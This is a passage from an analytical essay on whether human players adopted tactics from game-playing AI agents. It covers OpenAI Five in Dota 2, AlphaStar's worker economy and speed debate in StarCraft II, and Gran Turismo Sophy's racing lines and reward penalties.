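He did not think everything about the agent was worth copying. At times OG assumed the agent knew something they did not, then realised that its move had not been very clever. He thought OG should have refused to fight when all five of the agent's heroes came together. Against a stronger human team, he said, they would have spread out and attacked elsewhere on the map.

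Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, OG's captain, talked mostly about how to beat the agent. He thought OG would be fine if the game was even at 20 minutes, and JerAx agreed that the agent was especially strong between five and 15 minutes. N0tail also believed that OG would win at least one game out of five and would start to win very reliably with 50 games of practice. According to Irpan, he thought OG could exploit flaws in how the agent handled vision (which parts of the map each team can see).

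### The public Arena

OpenAI did not give OG those 50 games, but five days after the match it opened the Arena, the four-day public event in which 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and won 42. The agent's 99.4% win rate is slightly inflated because OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, and some people left as soon as they saw the line-ups. Without the abandoned games, humans won 42 of 4,117, or about 1%.

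The agent did not learn during the event, so a method that worked once could work again. The first human win came after about 459 games, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, and only three teams won in the first 1,000. Two teams later had winning streaks of between three and ten games. They had apparently found a reliable method, and WIN.gg reports that teams repeated whatever had worked for them. Neither WIN.gg nor Berner and colleagues describe what the winners did.

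The streaks suggest that N0tail was right about the value of repeated practice, although human opponents would have changed their play after losing a few times to the same plan.

The Arena also had a cooperative mode, in which people played alongside copies of the agent. This may have been a better way to learn from it, since a human playing support could experience having a larger share of the gold. OpenAI said people who tested this mode before the event reported learning from their AI teammates. It did not say what they learned or whether they used it later.

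### Would the tactics work in the full game?

The most common objection to copying OpenAI Five is that it played a smaller version of the game, without most of the heroes. Irpan thought that its strategies might not carry over to the full version for this reason. Readers of Dotabuff added that some of the missing heroes can kill whole waves of creeps quickly and defend towers for a long time. One reader gave the example of Keeper of the Light, and argued that a team with such a hero could delay OpenAI Five's attack until the team's own rich cores became too strong.

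Another reader argued that an even spread of gold suits a team with perfect coordination. If no hero can win a fight alone, all five have to attack the right target and time their spells well. The agent was very good at this and at predicting how much damage its heroes could survive.

In its article, Dotabuff accepts that people cannot match this precision but still considers the tactics worth trying. Even with restricted rules, the agent had arrived at much the same basic strategy as human players, with one hero in the middle and two or three in each side lane. The reasons for moving between lanes also apply to human teams, as CDEC's success suggests. Dotabuff adds that people can learn from a tactic even when they lose with it.

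Some evidence also suggests that the agent's style did not depend on a favourable patch. In January 2019, patch 7.21 slowed the game down. Raghuram argues in *4 Changes in 7.21 that completely changes the meta* that the patch was meant to discourage teams from grouping up and rushing the enemy's base. OpenAI Five beat OG on a version of that patch. This answers part of the objection, though the heroes best suited to stopping a rush may still have been missing.

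In OpenAI's experiments, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. This suggests that an agent could have learned a much fuller version of the game, but nobody knows whether it would have used the same tactics.

An agent's preferences can also reflect its own weaknesses. OpenAI Five rated the hero Earthshaker poorly because it had trouble with the geometry of his spell that creates a wall across the ground. A human team that followed this rating would avoid him for a reason that did not apply to it. OG picked Earthshaker in the second game.

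Some of the agent's aggression may have been left over from the old courier rule. The agent trained with the extra couriers for its first seven weeks, and Berner and colleagues say that it kept many characteristics from early training. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the agent that had beaten OG. If Rerun also shared its gold and bought back early, the old rule would be a less likely explanation for those habits, but Berner and colleagues do not compare the two agents' styles.

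Early buybacks are the easiest of the three habits for a human team to copy, since they require a decision and enough gold rather than fast reactions. They also depend heavily on the price Valve sets. Sharing gold and moving between lanes depend less on a single rule, but both need five players to agree on a plan.

### Did OG win the 2019 championship by playing like the AI?

OG won The International again in August 2019 and became the first team to win it twice. The story that they had learned from the AI is easy to believe because they had lost to it only four months earlier, JerAx had praised its approach, and they won several games very quickly. Red Bull describes a 28-minute win over Newbee and a win over Evil Geniuses in which OG attacked before the opponent's main core had collected enough gold to fight. They won one game of the final in 23 minutes, according to WIN.gg's *OG wins The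 International 2019 becomes first repeat TI champion*.

But the people involved credit this fast style to Team Liquid. Kuro "KuroKy" Salehi Takhasomi, who captained Liquid when they won The International in 2017, says in Dot Esports' *KuroKy reveals how N0tail and OG ‘stole’ their playstyle to become back-to-back* that OG "literally stole our stuff and took it to the next level", finishing the process at the 2019 championship. He was speaking years later and had an interest in crediting his own team, but N0tail also credited Liquid's style for both of OG's titles. OG won the first in August 2018, eight months before they played OpenAI Five.

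OG's line-up had also changed. Anathan "ana" Pham, one of their core players in 2018, took a long break after that championship and returned in March 2019. Rivalry's *OG's second International and the nature of winning TI* links his return to clearly better results, including a top-six finish at a major tournament in Paris. The LiquidDota interviewer who spoke to JerAx just after the AI match already thought that OG were recovering their old form with ana, so the recovery seems to have begun before OG could have learned anything from the match.

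OG's best-known strategy at the championship had little to do with the agent's play. They gave ana the hero Io, which teams normally used as a support, and made it one of their main sources of damage. This fits JerAx's remark that players should think less narrowly about supports and cores. But Io was not among the agent's 17 heroes, and Red Bull reports that ana had asked to play it. Valve had redesigned Io in January 2019 and removed it from Captain's Mode, the format tournaments use. OG could use the strategy only because Valve later allowed Io back.

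In other games, OG played differently from the agent. They won the last two games of their series against PSG.LGD with Alchemist, which Dot Esports had listed in 2018 among the heroes that take most of a team's gold. In one of those wins, they waited until Alchemist had bought an expensive item, then immediately forced a fight. OG had lost the first game of the series after ana died and had no buyback for two minutes, during which PSG.LGD destroyed their base. Red Bull does not say whether he had already used it or could not afford it, but the loss shows why human teams save buybacks for their cores.

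The game also changed between April and August. Softpedia's *Dota 2 Changelog* (2019) lists changes to the strength of many heroes at the end of July, less than a month before the championship.

No OG player appears to have credited the AI with the victory. WIN.gg's *Ceb discusses OG win Chinese crowd at The International 2019* reports that Sébastien "Ceb" Debs spoke of his teammates' skill, understanding of the game and friendship. The match may have influenced OG in small ways, for example by making JerAx more willing to take gold as a support. But the only evidence for the story is one interview and a loose resemblance in speed, which Liquid's influence explains better.

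No published count of early buybacks or gold shares in professional games before and after the match appears to exist either. Anyone with the recordings could make one by noting, for each team, the level at which heroes first bought back and the richest hero's share of the team's gold at 15 minutes. That share would be 40% in the uneven team from the buyback example and 25% in the even one. If players had learned from the agent, the change should be larger in OG, Alliance and SG Esports than in teams that never played it.

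The count would have to stop in November 2019, because a patch that month made supports richer regardless of what their teams had learned. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *November 26, 2019 Patch*, observer wards, which supports had usually paid for, became free, and poorer heroes got a larger share of the gold for helping with a kill. The patch also gave every player a courier, much like the rule that had shaped OpenAI Five's early style, except that enemies could kill these couriers.

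## AlphaStar's extra workers in StarCraft II

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, kept building workers, the units that collect a player's income, well past the number at which most professionals stop. Any player could have copied this habit immediately because, like OpenAI Five's early buybacks, it takes a decision rather than fast hands. AlphaStar won all ten of its recorded games against two professionals, and some viewers wondered whether human players had been running their economies wrongly. Two years later, a forum commenter knew of nobody in South Korea's main league who had adopted the habit.

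### Workers, bases and raids

Each player in StarCraft II commands one of three races: Protoss, Terran or Zerg. Protoss workers, called Probes, carry minerals from a nearby field to the player's main building, the Nexus. The player spends the minerals on more workers, an army and eventually a second Nexus beside a fresh field. Players call adding this second Nexus "expanding".

A normal field has eight clusters of minerals, and only one worker can mine a cluster at a time. Two workers share a cluster well, because one can mine while the other carries its load home. A third often finds the cluster occupied and adds less, and a fourth usually adds nothing. The workers at a field, known as the mineral line, are therefore fully efficient up to 16. Their income peaks at 24, which is called saturation. Nebu's *Game Guide*, an article on the website of the game's developer, Blizzard, recommends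 16 to 24 workers. Strong players generally stop at about 16 and send further workers to a new base, where each earns more. They often call a line oversaturated when it has well over 16, although its income keeps rising until 24.

Workers are also a target. Nebu advises players who want to damage an opponent's economy to attack the mineral line, because many workers stand there in the open. Workers that run away also stop mining, so the opponent can lose much more from a raid by a few fast or flying units than those units are worth.

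### From human replays to a league of agents

After AlphaStar had learned to imitate human games, DeepMind put copies of it into a league, where they learned by playing each other. DeepMind said in January 2019 that it kept freezing some agents and branching new ones off them, and gave agents different goals. One agent might have to beat a single rival, while another might have to beat many rivals and build more of a particular unit. The league ran for 14 days, during which each agent played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft.

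In December 2018, agents from this league beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO was a top Zerg player, but he had to play Protoss because the agents could play only Protoss against Protoss. A week later, agents with more training beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. The professionals met a different agent in each game, so they could not study one opponent's habits and adjust. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa beat a new version live.

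DeepMind then built a larger league for all three races. Vinyals and colleagues describe three main agents, one for each race, and nine "exploiters" meant to find weaknesses. Three of the exploiters trained only against the current main agents, and the other six looked for flaws that the whole league shared. After 44 days of training, the main agents reached Grandmaster on Blizzard's ranked server, a level reserved for the top 200 players in each region. The Protoss agent had the highest rating, 6,275, compared with 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg.

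Even after all its games against other machines, AlphaStar depended heavily on what it had learned from people. In a simplified test, an agent that used human games in every way DeepMind had devised reached an internal rating of 1,540, while one that used none reached 149. The extra workers stand out because AlphaStar departed from human practice on something players had thought about for years.

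### Why it built so many

Early in the first league, agents often won with risky surprise attacks. As opponents learned to stop these attacks, other strategies replaced them. According to Google DeepMind, the new strategies included building a stronger economy with more workers than a base would normally have, and sacrificing two Oracles, a kind of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

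DeepMind presented the extra workers as a way to increase income, while many players saw them as protection against raids. Irpan (2019) noted that AlphaStar never stopped building workers, even when this delayed its first expansion, and that the surplus gave it some redundancy if raiders got through. The two explanations are compatible. If agents in the league often raided each other's workers, an agent with some to spare would have won more of those games. But DeepMind did not report training a league without raids to see whether agents would still build extra workers.

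The habit may also have had no particular purpose. Readers of Young's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* argued about this. One thought commentators were too quick to see an intention behind every odd move, when some behaviour might just have survived training. Another replied that every move served to win, and found it interesting that building more Probes than humans do led to more wins. The first reader has a point. An agent is rewarded for the whole game, so a slightly harmful habit can survive for a long time if the agent wins for other reasons. Always building another worker is also easier to learn than stopping at the right moment.

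### What the extra workers cost and earn

PiousFlea (2010), in *Scientifically measuring mining speed*, timed workers with a stopwatch on a specially built map. Sixteen workers earned about 672 minerals per minute at the game's normal speed, and 24 earned about 816. Competitive games run 1.4 times as fast, a setting that Liquipedia's *Game Speed* lists as "Faster", which gives these incomes per real minute:

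| Workers on one mineral field | Minerals per minute |
|---|---|
| 8 | 470 |
| 16 | 941 |
| 24 | 1,142 |
| 32 | 1,142 |

A Probe costs 50 minerals. Each of the first 16 brings in about 59 minerals a minute and earns back its cost in 51 seconds. Each of the next eight adds only about 25 a minute on average, so it takes two minutes to do the same. Another player repeated PiousFlea's test on an ordinary map and measured a slightly smaller gain, which would raise that to about two minutes and 13 seconds. AlphaStar's ranked games lasted around ten minutes, so the extra workers had time to earn back their cost even if nobody raided them.

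Extra workers are more valuable when a player is raided. Suppose one player has 16 workers, another has 24, and each loses eight. The first player's income falls by half, from 941 minerals a minute to 470, while the second player's falls from 1,142 to 941. Both then build a replacement every 12 seconds. By the time they have replaced all eight, after 97 seconds, the first player has lost about 428 minerals of income and the second about 184. The extra workers save the second player about 245 minerals, in addition to the 202 a minute they normally bring in.

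But the eight extra workers cost 400 minerals, enough for four Zealots, the basic Protoss soldiers. How often raids must succeed for the extra workers to be worth their cost depends on how soon the player needs those soldiers. The next table rests on two assumptions: the extra workers must repay their cost in the period before a decisive battle, and any raid comes at the start of that period and kills eight workers.

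| Time until the battle | Income added without a raid | Still missing from the 400 | Saved by a raid before the battle | Games in which the raid must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 202 | 198 | 202 | 98% |
| 1½ minutes | 302 | 98 | 241 | 41% |
| 2 minutes | 403 | 0 | 245 | None |

The extra workers help much less against smaller raids. When a raid kills four workers, having extras saves the player only 68 minerals, because the player is short of fewer workers and replaces them sooner. With a minute and a half to go, the extra workers would pay off only if the player suffered more than one such raid in every game. They are useful as protection mainly against heavy losses in a short period of the game, because after two minutes they have paid for themselves even without a raid.

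Crowding one mineral field looks worse if the player could have had a second base. Twenty-four workers spread over two fields all work at the full rate and earn 1,411 minerals a minute, 269 more than they would on one field. If a raid kills eight, the 16 survivors earn 941 either way. So if the second field is equally safe, crowding one field earns less however often raids succeed, because a raid can only erase the second base's advantage for a while.

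In a real game, the second field is often less safe, and the player first has to build a Nexus there. It costs 400 minerals, which is the price of the eight extra Probes, or about 25 seconds of income from 16 workers. Kantuva/Uvantak, in *LotV Economy Worker Pairing*, points out that a new base adds no mineral income until the player has more workers than the old one can use efficiently. Sixteen workers earn the same on one field as on two. Human players routinely build extra workers while the second Nexus is under construction and send them across as soon as it is ready. More unusually, AlphaStar built the extra workers first and expanded later.

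Professionals therefore had good reasons for their habit, but building extra workers was not unreasonable either. It does little harm in a longer game, and its main danger is that the player has a smaller army for the first two minutes.

### What players made of it

The first reactions were divided. The opening post of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a thread on the Team Liquid forum, listed the extra Probes among several decisions that professionals would consider questionable. One reader was disappointed that the agent had not learned to distribute its workers properly, one of the first things beginners learn. Another had hoped for something that would challenge what people knew about the game, and wondered whether the extra Probes might do that. A third wrote, apparently as a joke, that oversaturation was the future of StarCraft. Irpan thought it was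 too early to tell whether people should copy the agent, but found it exciting that this was even debatable.

AI researcher Vanessa Volz raised a different doubt in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, saying that the professionals had trouble reacting to AlphaStar's overproduction of workers and Stalkers, a basic Protoss combat unit, because it was unfamiliar. The tactic may have worked through surprise rather than better strategy. If so, it would lose much of its value once many players had seen it. This probably applies more to the Stalkers than to the workers. An opponent used to facing 16 workers may misjudge how large an army is coming, but the extra income does not depend on surprise.

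The professionals who played the agent praised it in general terms. TLO said it had shown him strategies he had not thought of, and that there might still be unexplored ways of playing. MaNa said he had realised how much his own game relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. After the ranked games later in 2019, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said the agent's unusual play made him question how much of the game professionals had explored.

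In these statements, none of the three players mentions workers or says that he used one of AlphaStar's tactics against a person. MaNa's remark comes closest to a lesson, but it is about a weakness in his own play rather than something the agent did. All three statements come from DeepMind's announcements, and TLO was not an independent judge, because he helped DeepMind set the later agent's speed limits and co-authored the scientific paper about it. The statements suggest that the matches made the players more open to new ideas, but they don't show whether anyone acted on this.

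Neither Irpan nor Korzekwa (2019) describes anyone trying AlphaStar's extra workers against people, though streams would have been a natural place to do so, since little is at stake. MaNa discussed the matches on his own livestream, which Irpan recommends for its analysis. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa recounts that Lowko, a Dutch streamer and commentator, unknowingly beat what seems to have been AlphaStar on the ranked server. Reviewing the recording on stream, Lowko noticed that his opponent had used no control groups, the hotkeys every strong human player uses to select units.

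### A thousand games without the tactic?

The most specific claim about adoption comes from a forum commenter, who wrote at the end of 2020 that professionals had played 1,003 games in the GSL, South Korea's leading StarCraft II league, since AlphaStar's demonstration. As far as the commenter knew, no player in those games had built extra workers to guard against raids. Some had built too many for other reasons, such as being trapped in their base by the opponent, preparing to move workers to a new base, or carrying out a timed attack. The commenter concluded that professionals thought AlphaStar was wrong.

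Only the number of games in this claim is a count. The commenter relied on knowledge of the league and did not claim to have checked the number of workers in all 1,003 games. Viewers also cannot see why a player builds a worker. A player who made four extra Probes as a precaution and later moved them to a second base would look the same as one who had planned the move from the start.

Suppose someone had watched all 1,003 games and could recognise the tactic every time. If professionals had used it in 0.3% of games, the viewer would have had only about a 5% chance of never seeing it, so the true figure would very probably be lower. If the viewer recognised the tactic only one time in ten, never seeing it would be compatible with use in 3% of games. AlphaStar had also shown the tactic only in games between two Protoss players. If one GSL game in nine was of this kind, there were about 111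 relevant games, and at the same one-in-ten recognition rate, players could have used the tactic in roughly a quarter of them without the commenter noticing.

The real figure is probably much lower than a quarter, because commentators talk constantly about worker counts and would have noticed a Protoss player who regularly delayed expanding to reach 24 workers. The claim is decent evidence that the full version of AlphaStar's habit did not become standard in Korea, but poor evidence about whether players built a few extra workers, what players did in Europe and America, or what players tried in practice games.

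A rise in small worker surpluses would not prove much either, because some players built them before anyone had seen AlphaStar. In June 2017, *RotterdaM sometimes uses 18 workers (mineral line)* (NeoBlade, 2017) pointed out that RotterdaM, a Grandmaster Protoss player and well-known commentator, sometimes put 18 workers on a mineral line. Two workers above 16 disturb the others very little, so they probably gather minerals at almost the full rate, and a player may want them just for the income. Irpan also knew of earlier players who had massed workers, though they often stopped before the mineral field reached its maximum.

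Recorded games could settle most of this. A StarCraft II replay contains every command both players gave, so a program could count the workers on the first mineral field when a player starts a second Nexus. In Protoss mirrors, a shift from about 16 towards 24 after January 2019 would contradict the commenter. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for professional games.

### Stalkers and the dispute over speed

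Professionals may have avoided building extra workers because they could not fight as well as AlphaStar. Spending 400 minerals on workers leaves a smaller army, which is less of a problem for an agent that gets more out of each soldier. One participant in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* guessed that the agent's control of its units was worth 10 to 20% more army. If that is roughly right, it could have made up for a few missing Zealots. Building the extra workers doesn't require fast play, but surviving the two minutes until they have mined back the minerals spent on them may.

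The agent's Stalkers show more clearly how hard this kind of play is to execute. A Stalker shoots from a distance and can Blink, or jump instantly to a nearby spot. If the player Blinks a damaged Stalker back just before it dies, the enemy has to find a new target while the Stalker keeps shooting from behind the others. A person can do this with one group for a while. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar attacked from several sides with separate groups, repeatedly advancing and retreating with each. MaNa had built Immortals, the usual answer to Stalkers, but the agent wore them down until none were left.

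A player who copied this army without matching AlphaStar's control would probably lose to the Immortals. In the live game, MaNa scouted another large force of Stalkers and defeated it with Immortals. Irpan suspected that building so many Stalkers might make sense only with superhuman control.

DeepMind at first played down the agent's speed, reporting an average of about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Many viewers disagreed because the averages did not reflect short bursts of faster play. According to Irpan, DeepMind's limits allowed 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, and viewers saw the rate briefly reach 900 or even 1,500. DeepMind later added a note that the agent's effective bursts were sometimes faster than those of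 either professional.

Korzekwa tried to settle the matter by examining AlphaStar's five games against MaNa and 15 games between professionals. The professionals often exceeded 550 actions per minute for five seconds, but mostly outside combat. MaNa's peaks came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between selections without giving new orders. In combat, the professionals usually peaked between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar peaked in combat, reaching nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, and it wasted none of those actions.

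Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, though he said he was not an expert at the game and had to judge which moments counted as combat. But the gap between 450 and 500 understates the difference, because many human actions are repeated clicks or held-down keys, while each of AlphaStar's was a precise order. Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar could also see the whole visible map without moving a camera.

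A former semi-professional argued in the comments on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so it makes no sense to treat speed as separate from good play. This is a fair defence of AlphaStar's victory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn from the agent, because a person who copies its strategy still can't think as fast.

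For the ranked games later in 2019, DeepMind made the agent use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, but each action could count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap is hard to compare with human figures. Korzekwa looked at recordings that players believed to be of AlphaStar and found that, outside combat, it peaked at no more than 380 actions a minute on the game's counter. TLO felt that a human could in theory do everything the new agent did. The agent also played more oddly than before, sometimes walling itself into its own base or keeping to a failing plan, and MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. Players who wanted to learn from these games had to separate the good ideas from the mistakes.

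Limiting an agent to roughly human speed makes its tactics easier to copy and may also help it find more tactics worth copying. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different speed limits and found, as expected, that much tighter limits made them weaker. To their surprise, looser limits did too. They suggest that a very fast agent may spend its training refining how it fights instead of exploring a variety of strategies.

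Since then, researchers have used less computing power than DeepMind did to train StarCraft II agents that are competitive with professionals in 20-game series. As of late 2026, play at this level is no longer remarkable for an AI.

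## Gran Turismo Sophy and racing lines

Players of a racing game can learn from an agent by putting a recording of its lap on the screen and following it. Sony AI, Sony's research company, built the agent Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, to race the best players of *Gran Turismo Sport*. In 2021 it beat three of them on an empty track and a team of four in traffic. Several said they had learned from it. One of them, Valerio Gallo, later improved his best lap by 0.285 seconds. This seems to be the only published measurement of a driver's lap times before and after seeing the agent's line.

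### Braking point, entry and exit

A racing line is the path a driver takes along the track. The best line depends on grip, because a tyre can produce only a limited force, and a driver who uses most of it for braking has little left for turning. In a corner of radius *r*, the highest possible speed is

*v* = √(*ar*),

where *a* is the greatest sideways acceleration the tyres can provide. A wider arc therefore allows a higher speed. Drivers usually approach a corner from the outside of the track, cut to the inside edge in the middle of the turn, and drift back to the outside, a path they call out-in-out.

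On a right-angled bend 12 metres wide with an inner edge of radius 20 metres, a driver who stays in the middle follows an arc of radius 26 metres, while one who uses the whole track can follow an arc of radius about 61 metres, ignoring the width of the car. If the maximum sideways acceleration *a* is 12 metres per second squared, the first driver can take the bend at 64 km/h and the second at 97 km/h.

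The driver also has to decide when to brake, and braking late can gain time on the way into a corner but lose more on the way out. Suppose two drivers approach at 200 km/h and slow to 90. One brakes five metres later and gains 0.11 seconds, because he covers those five metres at 200 km/h while the other covers them at 90. But the late braker is still slowing down when the other is ready to accelerate, and leaves the corner at 100 km/h instead of 105. If both then accelerate at 4 metres per second squared along a 300-metre straight, the late braker loses 0.17 seconds. A driver can easily notice only the gain, because it comes all at once while the loss builds up along the straight.

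### Training a fast driver with manners

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe training Gran Turismo Sophy from scratch on 10 to 20 PlayStation 4 consoles, each running up to 20 cars. Ten times a second, the agent chose how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its main reward was the distance it advanced along the track. Within a day or two, it was faster than 95% of the players in a public ranking. It then trained for at least nine more days to gain a few tenths of a second, and drove more than 45,000 hours in total.

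Speed alone did not make it a good racer. If the car ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward for progress without risking a crash. The researchers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on opponents, along with these penalties:

| What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The car left the track | Grew with the time off the track and the speed |
| The car touched a wall | Grew with the contact time and the square of the speed |
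| The tyres slid sideways | Grew with the amount of slip (not used at the fastest track) |
| The car touched another car | Fixed, whoever was at fault |
| The agent hit a car from behind | Added to the fixed penalty, and grew with the square of the difference in speed |
| The collision was probably unsporting | A further fixed penalty (used only at the fastest track) |

The fourth penalty is deliberately unfair because it punishes the agent for every collision, whoever is at fault. In serious Gran Turismo races, human stewards watch each incident and decide who was to blame, using rules that leave a lot to their judgement. When the researchers tried to imitate these decisions in the reward, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. Penalising every collision was cruder but worked better, though it was still hard to get right. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™,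 Five Years On* (2026) reports that in tests a week before the first team race, the agents crashed into opponents and blocked them so aggressively that stewards would have disqualified them. The team changed the rewards and trained new agents in that week.

Plain self-play also failed in traffic. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself then runs into the back of the car. The researchers trained GT Sophy against a mixture of opponents, including earlier agents and the game's slower built-in AI. A retired competitive driver helped them choose situations for it to practise. Human advice therefore shaped GT Sophy's tactics in traffic more than it shaped its lines on an empty track.

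### The time trials and races of 2021

In the middle of 2021, three top drivers each tried to beat the agent's lap time on a different track. They could see its "ghost", a transparent car that repeats a recorded lap. Wurman and colleagues give these best times in seconds:

| Driver | Track | Driver's best | GT Sophy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Jones | Dragon Trail Seaside | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
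| Valerio Gallo | Lago Maggiore | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Igor Fraga | Circuit de la Sarthe | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

Four copies of the agent then raced four Japanese drivers, Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu, on the same three tracks. The human team won by 86 points to 70 on 2 July. The agent won the first two races, but the humans took first and second at Sarthe, the Le Mans circuit, where points counted double.

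Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) explains what went wrong there. The agent slowed needlessly when another car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, because it had seldom met that situation in training. On the last lap, one copy of the agent passed Yamanaka, then braked and let him by when he attacked again. Its training opponents had never been fast enough to pass it back. Sony AI corrected both faults in the 111 days before the rematch on 21 October. Copies of the agent finished first and second in every race of the rematch, and their team won by 104 to 52.

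Even the improved agent made choices that a good driver should not copy. It passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough room to pass it back before the next corner. It also fought to overtake drivers who were about to serve a penalty, instead of waiting for them to slow down.

### Corner 20 at Sarthe

Wurman and colleagues compare Fraga's best lap at Sarthe with the agent's, and single out corner 20. Fraga braked later than the agent and at first caught up a little, but he then had to brake for longer, left the corner more slowly and lost more than he had gained. The same happened in most of the hard corners where he fell behind, and over the whole lap he lost 1.8 seconds to the agent.

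Jones described the same mistake at the first turn of Dragon Trail Seaside. She braked later than the agent, but it had a much better exit and beat her to the next corner. She said she had not noticed this until she saw the agent do it, and then thought, "Okay, I should do that instead".

Fraga's own description sounds different, because he said the agent was very fast turning into corners, whereas human drivers give up some speed on entry to place the car better for the exit. This can fit the recording if the agent started and finished braking earlier, so that it was travelling faster when it turned. A player who had only heard that the agent entered corners fast might try to copy it by braking even later, which would make the problem worse, so the ghost is a better guide than the description.

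Braking earlier is not always faster. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, simpler agent that researchers at Sony and the University of Zurich built for time trials, and attributes some of its speed to braking later than the fastest human. The agent won by 0.15 seconds on one track, following a path very similar to the human's. It had learned to drive out-in-out without seeing anyone do so. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) also calls GT Sophy's preferred line through one Maggiore corner a classic out-in-out. The agents and human drivers found the same kind of line independently, much as OpenAI Five and professional teams both learned to give up the safe lane.

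### What the drivers said they learned

Jones gave the most specific account of what she learned. In some corners she had been going out wide and cutting back in, while the agent went all the way around, and she said this taught her a lot about lines. But she did not think she could use everything she saw. In *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, published a year after her time trial, she described the agent dropping a wheel onto the grass and skidding into the turn, which she thought she could do perhaps once in a hundred attempts. She told Scientific American that she would never attempt the agent's lines in a race (*AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo*, 2022).

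The reward scheme may explain why the agent drove with a wheel on the grass. The game counts a car as off the track only when at least three tyres are out of bounds, so the agent received no off-course penalty for a single wheel. Human drivers race under the same rule, but they usually avoid the grass because a small error there can end in a spin.

Fraga said the agent had found a kind of line that drivers had never realised was possible. Yamanaka said there was a lot to learn from the agent, and that its original ways of going faster made sense once people saw them. According to Gran Turismo's official news, Miyazono said he had "really learned a lot from the AI agent". By the summer of 2022, he had tried to copy some of its lines through corners after it showed him they were possible.

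Miyazono came closest of these drivers to describing transfer, but the article does not say which corners he tried, whether he became faster, or whether he used the lines against other people. None of the other drivers described using the agent's lines in a later human race either. Most of their comments come from Sony's publications, which were unlikely to quote a driver who had learned nothing. Jones's doubts make her account more convincing, because she separated a lesson she could use from a trick she could not.

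### Gallo's faster lap

Gallo's best time at Maggiore improved from 114.466 seconds in the time trial to 114.181 in a ranking that the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, collected afterwards. That was slightly faster than the lap the agent had beaten him with. He was the only one of more than 17,700 players in the ranking whose time fell within the range of 100 laps by the agent. He was also the only driver whom Wurman and colleagues compare with the agent on that track who had seen its line.

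This before-and-after comparison covers only one driver, who was already among the best in the world. He may have been the fastest at Maggiore before he saw the ghost. He also had more time to practise before the second measurement. Jones recalled that Sony had told her not to practise for her time trial. If Gallo had the same instruction, he may already have been able to set a much faster time than his first.

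A driver's best lap can improve without any learning, because more attempts give more chances of a very good one. Fuchs and colleagues invited a driver from the top 1% of players, and that driver's lap times had a standard deviation of 0.48 seconds. If those times followed a normal distribution, the best of 100 laps would on average be about 0.47 seconds faster than the best of ten. Real lap times cannot keep getting faster indefinitely, and Gallo is probably more consistent than that driver, so the effect on his time would have been smaller. It could still account for much of his 0.285-second improvement.

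Gallo said that he always trained with someone else's ghost, and that training with such a fast one was bringing him closer to his own limits, though not close to the agent. A faster human's ghost might have helped him in the same way, if one had existed. He won the game's Nations Cup that year after coming second in 2020, but Wurman and colleagues do not connect the win with the agent.

### Testing a line alone

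Copying a racing line avoids several of the obstacles that made AI tactics from Dota 2 and StarCraft II hard for players to adopt. A driver can watch a replay of the agent's lap from any angle and see exactly where it braked. On an empty track, the driver has no opponent who might counter the line and no teammates who must agree to it, and can check whether it works by comparing lap times.

The driver also needs much less practice to find out whether the agent's line is faster. Suppose it is faster by 0.285 seconds, and the driver's laps vary as much as those of the driver Fuchs and colleagues invited. About 45 laps on each line would then give the driver an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That takes about three hours at Maggiore, whereas detecting a small rise in win rate can take thousands of games. The driver would need to alternate between the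 two lines, because otherwise the second would benefit from practice on the first.

Slow human reactions seem to limit lap times less than one might expect. GT Sophy responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while professional athletes need about 200 to 250. But when Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, all three versions still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore. The objection about machine speed, which viewers argued over fiercely in AlphaStar's case, is therefore weaker here. The earlier agent of Fuchs and colleagues did much worse with a 100-millisecond delay, braking too late and hitting a wall, but it had not trained with the delay. An agent that has trained with one can begin each movement in advance, as people do on a track they know.

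Consistency is a more serious limit. Over ten laps, the earlier agent's times had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, while the human driver's was 32 times as large. GT Sophy's average lap at Maggiore was about as fast as the best lap any human had recorded there. GT Sophy also received exact data on the position of the track's edges and the load and slip of each tyre, which a person has to judge from the screen and the feel of the wheel.

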